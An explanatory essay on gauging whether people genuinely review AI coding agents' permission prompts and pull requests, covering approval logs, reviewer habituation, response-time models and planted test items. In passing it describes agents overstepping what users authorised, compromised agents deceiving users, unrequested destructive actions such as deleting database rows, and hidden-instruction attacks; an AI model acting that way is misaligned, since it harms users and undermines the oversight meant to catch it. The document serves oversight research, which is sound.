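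An occasional refusal is not strong evidence of careful review. Someone who rarely reads may still refuse 0.5% of prompts, by accident or because a command looks alarming. The chance that this person refuses exactly one prompt in 100 is about 30%, compared with 15% for a careful reviewer who refuses 3%, so a record with one refusal still favours rubber-stamping by 2 to 1. All these calculations also treat each prompt as a separate test. If 80 of the 100 approvals were for the same test command, the record contains much less evidence than 100 separate decisions would.

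### Reviewers who became more approving

A log that covers several months makes it possible to compare each reviewer with their own earlier behaviour, which is a fairer comparison. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

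| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

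Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **Justified trust.** Reviewers learned that the agents' code was usually good and approved more of it for that reason.
- **Workload.** Reviewers had a growing backlog, so pull requests waited longer and people eventually approved them.
- **Habituation.** Reviewers inspected the code less after many uneventful reviews.

The researchers favour habituation over growing trust as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). If reviewers had merely come to trust the agents, the researchers argue, they would have approved more but inspected just as thoroughly.

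That argument depends on comments being a measure of inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they find something to say. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line as closely as before would approve more and comment less. Some of the drop may also come from the larger share of approving reviews, if those contain fewer comments. Suppose approving reviews never had inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4 throughout the seven months. The rise in approvals alone would then cut the average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the 0.79 observed. This is an extreme case, since approving reviews surely contain some comments. The researchers could test this explanation by checking whether comments also fell within approving reviews.

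The longer latency doesn't show the cause either. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests spent more time in a queue and less under active inspection, but they didn't measure active time. Latency was also almost unrelated to whether a reviewer approved.

Their controls rule out some alternative explanations better than others. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed about the same, so reviewers were not just getting smaller changes, but the changes could have improved without getting shorter. The researchers also estimated the effects of experience and calendar date separately for 343 reviewers and found that experience mattered more. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so this separation is unreliable.

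In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's in the same repositories. By June, their approval rate was about ten percentage points higher for agents than for people. This makes a general fall in standards unlikely, but it could also have happened because agents improved and people didn't. Among reviewers who dealt with several agents, approval rates for Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by similar amounts. This suggests that the cause wasn't one company's improvements, but all three agents were updated during the year, which could still explain the rise.

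The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code over time. If the share of pull requests that deserved approval rose from 28% to 42%, a reviewer whose standards never changed would have produced the same trend. Later bug fixes and reverted changes could help distinguish better code from habituation. If the pull requests that people approved late in the period led to more fixes and reverts than those they approved early, habituation would be much more plausible.

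Yu and colleagues also recommend a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer. This makes more sense for pull requests than for permission prompts. If decisions are independent, the chance of ten approvals in a row is about 1 in 21,000 at the 37% approval rate for pull requests, but 74% at the 97% rate for permission prompts. Ten similar pull requests may still arrive together and all deserve approval, so a long run is a reason to check the code again but doesn't show that the reviewer was careless. Only 5 of the 400 reviewers approved everything they reviewed.

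### Separating fast responses from slow ones

Educational researchers have spent nearly three decades trying to detect rapid guessing, in which a test-taker answers too quickly to have considered the question. One of their methods could be applied to approval times. It treats the recorded times as a mixture of two groups:

f(t) = p · r(t) + (1 − p) · e(t)

Here f(t) describes how common each response time t is overall, p is the share of rapid responses, and r(t) and e(t) describe the times of rapid and engaged responses. Researchers often assume that both groups are log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Software finds the values that best fit the data. The probability that a response with time t was rapid is then

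p · r(t) / f(t)

The cut-off is usually set at the time when this probability is 50%, although some methods use other points between the two groups.

Wu and colleagues used this approach to screen responses to their survey of developers. After earlier checks, 379 responses from social media and referrals remained, and their completion times seemed to form two groups. A two-group model fitted the times much better than a one-group model, and a response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group. They excluded every response under 13 minutes, which removed 251, or about two-thirds.

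The cut-off is plausible, since pilot participants took a median of 24 minutes and an openly advertised survey that pays six dollars attracts people who want only the money. But a good fit shows only that the times form two groups. It doesn't show that the faster group was careless, since a quick reader who skipped the optional questions might have finished honestly in 12 minutes. Slow responses were not all genuine either, and the researchers later excluded seven more by hand, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", as if copied from a chatbot.

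Approval times would be harder to interpret, because people also approve familiar commands quickly, and long delays can include time away from the desk. Even if speed did reflect care, the method would misclassify more approvals as the typical times for rapid and considered approvals got closer. The table below assumes equal numbers of each, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm of the time for both groups.

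| Median rapid approval | Median considered approval | Best cut-off | Misclassified in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 8 seconds | 4 seconds | 8% |
| 4 seconds | 8 seconds | 5.7 seconds | 24% |

In the example with medians of 4 and 8 seconds, a graph of the logarithms of the times would have only one peak. An analyst looking for two separate groups would not see them, even though half of the approvals were rapid.

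In *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) measured how often response-time cut-offs misclassify guesses and engaged responses. They used simulated tests, so they knew which responses were guesses. Engaged responses had a median of about 1.8 seconds. When 10% of responses were rapid guesses with a median of 0.09 seconds, the best possible cut-off misclassified 1.5% of all responses. When the median guess took 0.67 seconds, the best cut-off misclassified 6% of all responses and missed more than half of the guesses. Calling every response engaged would have misclassified only 10%.

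The log-normal mixture method did nearly as well as the best cut-off. When guesses were slower, it missed about two-thirds of them but almost never flagged an engaged test-taker. A flag from this method would therefore be fairly trustworthy, but the lack of one would be weak evidence of engagement. The method may do worse on real data, because Holopainen and colleagues generated times with the log-normal shape that it assumes. They cite an earlier experiment with real participants in which various methods misclassified 8% to 16.4% of responses.

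Researchers can avoid the need for two visible peaks if they also use the answers. In *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) have software try many cut-offs and keep the one at which knowing whether a response was fast or slow reveals most about the answer:

information gained = H(answer) − H(answer, given fast or slow)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. On a question with four options, guessers answer correctly about 25% of the time and engaged students usually do better, so response speed can provide a good deal of information about correctness.

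This method works poorly for approvals because the answers hardly vary. If people approve 97% of requests, the entropy of their answers is about 0.19 bits, compared with a maximum of 1 bit for a decision with two options. For a reviewer who has approved 100 requests in a row, the entropy is zero and the method can't produce a cut-off. Unlike a test, an approval log also has no answer key to show which requests people should have refused.

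### Predicting quality from clicks and scrolls

Crowd work, in which companies pay people online to do many small tasks, is one of the few fields where researchers have both detailed activity logs and scored results. In *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) recorded clicks, scrolling, mouse movements, key presses and pauses, and used these to train software to predict the quality of each piece of work. When workers picked out the nouns in a list of words, the software was 78% to 83% accurate at predicting who would pass, depending on which signals it used. When workers tagged images, it was 93% accurate at detecting cheating.

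The predictions were weakest for the task most like code review, in which workers read a passage and answered questions about it. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.26, so the logs accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. Comprehension seems to show up less in mouse movements than clicking through a list does.

In *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018), Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting whether each of a worker's judgements was correct. The 106 workers in their data judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. The software's predictions were 68.4% accurate. Predicting that every judgement was correct would have been 65.6% accurate, so using the activity log added about three correct predictions per 100. A simpler model, similar to the one from 2011, was less accurate than that constant guess.

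| Prediction | Accuracy from the log | Accuracy of always predicting the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a worker passed the noun task | 78% to 83% | 63% |
| Whether a worker cheated at tagging images | 93% | 85% |
| Whether one relevance judgement was correct | 68.4% | 65.6% |

A worker's history can be more useful than the details of one task. In the noun task, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.33 to 0.89 when Rzeszotarski and Kittur gave the software each worker's identity. Only 21 people had produced all 185 submissions, so the software often had other results from the same person. An organisation could do the same with reviewers only if it had scored some of their earlier reviews.

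Weak signals can still be useful when several people have judged the same thing. Goyal and colleagues had several judgements for many of the web pages and gave more weight to the ones that looked reliable from the log. The combined judgements were 72% accurate, compared with 64.9% for a simple majority vote. A company that asks three people to review a risky change could weight their verdicts the same way. But most approvals of agents' actions involve only one person, so this method can't be used for them.

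Logs can reveal more when they include what the person might have copied. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) grouped forecasters by their sequences of clicks. In one group, people tended to look at a chart of the consensus and submit the same forecast, which added no information. Something similar may happen when an AI tool posts a review before a person does. If a reviewer opens only the AI's verdict and always agrees with it, their approval adds little, even if the verdict is usually right.

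### From one approval to a whole team

For a single approval, a log can occasionally show that the person approved faster than anyone could have read the text. It can also show that a stored rule, not a person, allowed the action. It can't show that an approval was careful, and a person who approved at an ordinary speed with an ordinary result may have reviewed the action closely or barely at all.

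Comparing a reviewer's decisions with their earlier ones, or their handling of risky requests with their handling of routine ones, can justify talking to them. It can't establish whether they review carefully, because the agent, the code and the reviewer's knowledge may also have changed. These comparisons also need a reasonable number of decisions, and automatic review may leave the reviewer too few.

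Logs are better suited to groups, because an organisation can correct for known errors even when it can't say which approvals they affect. If it knows how often a cut-off detects rapid approvals and how often it wrongly flags considered ones, then

share of rapid approvals = (share below the cut-off − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example with medians of 4 and 8 seconds, the cut-off detects 76% of rapid approvals and wrongly flags 24% of considered ones. If 40% of a team's approvals fall below it, about 31% of all the team's approvals were rapid. But each approval below the cut-off has only a 58% chance of being rapid. The team could reasonably redesign its prompts on this evidence, but disciplining anyone on it would be unfair. The team would also need a source other than the log for the detection and false-flag rates.

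A few extra fields would make logs much more informative:

- **Whether the person opened the review target before deciding.** For `clear_sessions.py`, that means opening the script.
- **When the request first appeared in a window the person was using.** This would remove some of the waiting from approval latency.
- **Which rule or mode let an action run without a prompt.** Claude Code already records part of this. With the full history, an analyst could tell whether an approval rate changed because the person did or because the prompts did.
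- **The reason for each refusal.** Even a choice between "dangerous" and "not what I wanted" would help to show how often people refuse for ordinary reasons.
- **What happened afterwards.** A link from each approval to later reverts, fixes and incidents would provide some of the outcome data that the GitHub research lacked.

The most useful log entry for judging an individual reviewer would probably be whether they opened the review target. Suppose careful reviewers open the script before 80% of risky approvals, and people who rubber-stamp do so before 5%. Each risky approval without opening the script would then favour rubber-stamping by 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75 to 1. Three such approvals would give a ratio of about 107 to 1, much higher than the ratio from 100 straight approvals when careful reviewers refused 3% of prompts. These percentages are invented, and three approvals by a developer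 who watched the agent write all three scripts would not be independent evidence. Even so, the example shows how a few well-chosen observations can be stronger evidence than a long list of approvals.

This field, like active reading time, would become less reliable once managers used it to rate people. Outcomes are harder to fake, but they are known only later. Anthropic had to plant a dangerous command in each session to learn how its paid testers treated such commands, because their ordinary approvals could not have shown this.

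## Measuring attention with planted test items

A planted test item is a harmless request that looks like one the reviewer should refuse. Most real requests deserve approval, so careful and careless reviewers usually give the same answer. They should give different answers to a planted item, and whoever planted it knows the right answer.

One planted item can give better evidence of whether a reviewer is paying attention than a long approval log. Suppose attentive reviewers catch 80% of planted items and inattentive ones catch 10%. An inattentive reviewer is then 4.5 times as likely to miss a given item as an attentive one (0.90 / 0.20). In the earlier example, where 1 prompt in 1,000 was dangerous and careful reviewers refused nothing else, it would take about 1,670 approvals in a row to reach the same ratio.

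### False bombs in airport X-rays

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way, with a system called threat image projection. The idea is older than airport security. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to suggestions about radar monitors and industrial inspection that the psychologist Broadbent discussed in 1964.

The X-ray system adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of the bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the picture, because the bag might also contain a real threat. If it wasn't, someone checks the bag further. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes another message that appears when a screener doesn't respond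 to a planted picture in time.

Airports use the images to improve screening as well as to measure it. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and a screener may never see a real bomb. Planted images let screeners see threats more often and give them feedback they would otherwise lack. A screener's score therefore measures how well they screen when planted images are in use, and they may do worse without them.

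The largest test of the scores is by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to compare screeners reliably. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to luck in which images they happened to get. It rises with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

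new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. With only 10 images, k is 0.1 and the formula gives about 0.19, so most of the variation in scores would be luck. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images depending on the half-year.

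The number rose because the screeners became harder to tell apart as their average score approached and then passed 90%. Their scores may have risen because they improved or because they became familiar with the pictures, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

The researchers also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The association is modest, but nobody has yet shown as much for any measure of how people review agents' work. Screeners did better on the planted images than in the covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean someone would find 90% of real threats. An earlier study by Mitroff and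 colleagues found a correlation in one set of data and none in another.

### Anthropic's dangerous command

Anthropic used a planted item in the experiment it published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the evaluation was about.

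Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command (95% interval roughly 11.5% to 15.7%). Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers did worse on the commands the classifier allowed, blocking 5% of them compared with 15% of the rest. Some commands may simply be harder to recognise, for people and models alike.

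The testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study that found a similar decline among airport screeners, who detected fewer planted images after ten minutes when their workload was high. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, people who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and some of the testers' apparent decline would come from comparing different people.

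The 5% may reflect little detection. Claude Code users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts, and testers who refused at the same rate would block a few dangerous commands without noticing the danger. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish how often the testers refused harmless prompts. The classifier's 89% needs the same check, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%.

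The conditions make it hard to apply the 13.6% to real work. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose. Someone who approved a deletion in a test environment may have read it and reasonably concluded that it didn't matter, which would make the testers look less careful than working developers. Being evaluated could also have made them more careful, or more eager to finish the task they thought the study was about.

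Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product. It built the classifier and presumably helped decide which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and those may be the kind the classifier handles best. The March version missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous cases, found a significantly higher miss rate. Still, the gap between 800 and 6 is very large. If developers were three times as careful with their own code as the testers were, they would still catch only 41%.

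That comparison is about average reviewers. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because nobody knows how the most careful testers would have performed over many items.

The software developer Simon Willison responded on his blog the day after the announcement. He accepted that people tire of approving prompts and that auto mode is better than constantly asking them, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claim that it had stopped attacks that hide instructions in web pages and files.

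### When more of the requests are bad

An independent experiment from the same week gave a much higher figure. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved or refused each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and averaged about 8 seconds per decision.

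| Experiment | Requests that people should refuse | Refused correctly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |

The experiments used different people and tasks, so the table can't show that rarity caused the difference, though airport research would lead one to expect it. People who see a bad request every few minutes have a reason to keep looking. Yan also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while a shell command takes some expertise to interpret.

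The choice of item mattered even within Yan's experiment. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Both actions counted as overreach because nobody had asked for them, but a participant who allowed the phone call may have read the request and thought it was helpful. Without the phone call item, the blocking rate would have been about 68%. A company could therefore raise or lower its staff's scores by choosing different items.

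### Reading the prompt and recognising the danger

A developer can miss a planted item by not reading it, or by reading it and not seeing why it is dangerous. The remedies are different, because someone who doesn't read prompts may need fewer of them, while someone who doesn't understand them needs training or a clearer display. As a rough model,

share who catch the item = share who read it × share of readers who recognise the danger and refuse

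Anthropic measured only the left-hand side. If 95% of the testers would have refused the command when asked to study it, about 14% read it during the session, but if only 40% would have refused it, about 34% read it. A researcher could estimate the share who would have refused by showing people the same command again at the end of the session, without time pressure, and asking directly what it would do. This estimate would be slightly too high, because being asked would lead people to suspect that something is wrong.

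If the early and late groups were comparable, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that a failure to read closely was part of the problem, because people don't forget within an hour that deleting a database is dangerous.

Telling people that there are faults to find removes most of their inattention. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which presents a system for AI-assisted science, planted 36 errors in a paper that an agent had written and gave machine-learning researchers an hour to find inconsistencies and errors, as they would when reviewing for a conference. This design measures how well people recognise errors when asked to look for them, but not whether they would have looked without being asked.

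Reviewers can't see some dangers in the request itself. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to send an approved auditor a file it built from invoice records the user said must stay private. In their experiment, people who had a full log of earlier events approved 10 of 40 unsafe requests whose danger was visible in the request, and 29 of 80 whose danger depended on earlier steps. These groups are small, but catching a planted item of the second kind clearly takes more than attention to the request.

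Deception by the agent is even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 2.7% of 303 participants correctly identified attacks in which a compromised agent deceived its user, although 75.3% felt confident about spotting AI risks. Nearly everyone would score close to zero on a test made of such items, so the scores would be of little use for telling who had been paying attention.

### Harm in real sessions

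Anthropic also looked for harm in ordinary use, where developers do have something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

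The result is in the same direction as the experiment's, but it is much weaker evidence about reviewers. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
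| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |

With these invented numbers, auto mode would have the lower percentage but slightly more harm. If the safety systems flagged both modes equally often, auto mode's advantage would be real.

Developers also chose their own mode at the time. Those who opted into auto mode may have worked on different projects, or kept their agents further from live databases. The grading could also have made manual approval look worse than it was. If a developer approved a prompt to delete some rows but hadn't asked for the deletion in their instructions, the grader might have called it unintended even if the developer wanted it. And some commands in a manual session run under stored rules, so not every harmful action there was one that a person had seen and approved.

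### What planted items can show about one person

A single miss is weak evidence of inattention, because someone who catches 80% of items still misses one in five. The table below assumes the same catch rates as before, 80% for attentive reviewers and 10% for inattentive ones, and that 20% of reviewers are inattentive.

| Caught out of 3 | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the reviewer is inattentive |
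|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 to 1 for inattention | 96% |
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 for inattention | 39% |
| 2 | 14 to 1 for attention | 2% |
| 3 | 512 to 1 for attention | Under 0.1% |

One missed item would raise the probability of inattention from 20% to 53%. Three misses in a row are (0.90 / 0.20)³, or about 91, times as likely from an inattentive reviewer as from an attentive one. But an organisation that tests 1,000 attentive reviewers should expect about eight of them to miss all three.

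The calculation assumes that misses are independent and that each reviewer is consistently either attentive or inattentive. But three misses in one afternoon when a reviewer is tired are closer to a single observation, and the same person may be attentive on Monday and careless on Friday. Real catch rates are also likely to be closer together than 80% and 10%. If attentive reviewers caught 50% of planted items and inattentive ones 20%, three misses would favour inattention by only about 4 to 1.

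Anthropic's experiment can't be used to estimate the two rates, because each tester saw only one item. If the testers were a mixture of the 80% and 10% types, about 5% of them were attentive. But the overall result would be the same if every tester had a 13.6% chance of noticing. Testing each person several times would distinguish these possibilities.

A high score can also come from refusing too much. A common measure that allows for this is

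d′ = z(share of planted items refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who refuses 80% of planted items and 5% of harmless requests has a d′ of about 2.5. One who refuses 80% and 60% has about 0.6, and is mostly just refusing. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate this for their screeners, since the system didn't store usable records of false alarms.

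The harmless requests have to resemble the planted ones. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tests automatic approvers for coding agents, uses pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, but only one task in each pair would do damage. The web shop could do this with `python clear_sessions.py`. In one version the script deletes expired sessions, and in the other it deletes every session. A developer who judges by the command alone will give the same answer to both, so getting both right requires either opening the script or luck.

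### Costs and side effects

Planted items take people's time and may annoy them. A planted command takes only a few seconds to refuse, but a fault hidden in a pull request might take a colleague twenty minutes to find and explain. Someone who learns that the problem was invented may feel tricked, especially if a manager sees the result. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that planted images were part of the job. Telling developers to expect planted items would be fairer than testing them secretly, though it would probably make them more careful during the test.

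Reviewers might also learn to spot signs that an item is planted instead of signs that it is dangerous. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A planted command could stand out in the same way if it named a folder that the project doesn't have. A developer who had learned the signs would score well on the test but might still approve a real deletion.

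Telling reviewers whether an item was planted can also give false comfort. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. A developer who catches a test item might relax for the next twenty prompts, so the items need to arrive at unpredictable intervals, sometimes close together.

The software has to keep the test separate from the real work. If the developer refuses a planted command, the agent mustn't receive the refusal, or it will abandon a harmless action and try something else. If the developer approves it, they still haven't seen the agent's real command. In both cases the software should reveal the test and then show the real prompt. A fault planted in a diff is riskier because someone could merge it, so the software would have to block the merge until the fault was gone.

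The hardest problem may be that planted items are rare. At the airport's rate of about 3%, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day would see 100 planted items in about 67 working days. In OpenAI's illustrative figures for automatic review, three decisions in 10,000 actions reached a person. If 3% of those decisions were planted, it would take about 11 million actions to reach 100 planted items. An organisation could plant items more often, but then the developer would answer many invented requests for each real one. Where a model answers most prompts, it makes more sense to plant faults in plans and pull requests, which people still review.

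### Joining gaze, time and detection

Planted items could also show whether any of the other measures work. SHRP 2 made it possible to compare drivers' glances with crashes, and a similar study of agent users could compare gaze, dwell time and latency with whether the person caught the item. It might run as follows:

1. Recruit 200 developers who use a coding agent in manual mode, and have them work for several weeks on copies of their own projects, so that they know the code and care about the result.
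2. Give each developer 20 planted items at random times, each with a harmless twin. In some, the danger is visible in the prompt, and in others the developer has to open a script or read a diff to find it.
3. Record approval latency from the moment the request first appears on the screen, the time each file was displayed while the developer was active, and whether the developer opened the review target. For a smaller group, add a research eye tracker.
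4. At the end, show each developer the items they missed and ask what each would do, to separate failures to read from failures to recognise the danger.
5. Leave a randomly chosen group without planted items, to measure how much the items change the way people review.

At the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, 200 developers given 20 planted items each would catch about 540 and miss about 3,460. By comparison, the SHRP 2 analysis had 46 crashes.

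Long looks at caught items would prove little, as in the eye-tracking research on code review, because people also look longer at a danger once they have noticed it. It would be better to measure how long developers look at the ten ordinary requests before each item, and test whether those who had been reading them were more likely to catch it. SHRP 2 researchers compared each driver with their own uneventful driving. Similarly, comparing each developer's catches with their own misses on similar items would keep fast readers from being mistaken for careless ones.

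Any cut-offs from the study would need testing on developers who had not taken part. The planted items would need testing too, since a developer might learn to catch them and still miss real faults. To check for this, a company could copy the airports' covert test by having a colleague submit a pull request with a realistic fault through the usual channels. It could also follow the developers' real approvals for a year and count how many led to a revert or an incident.
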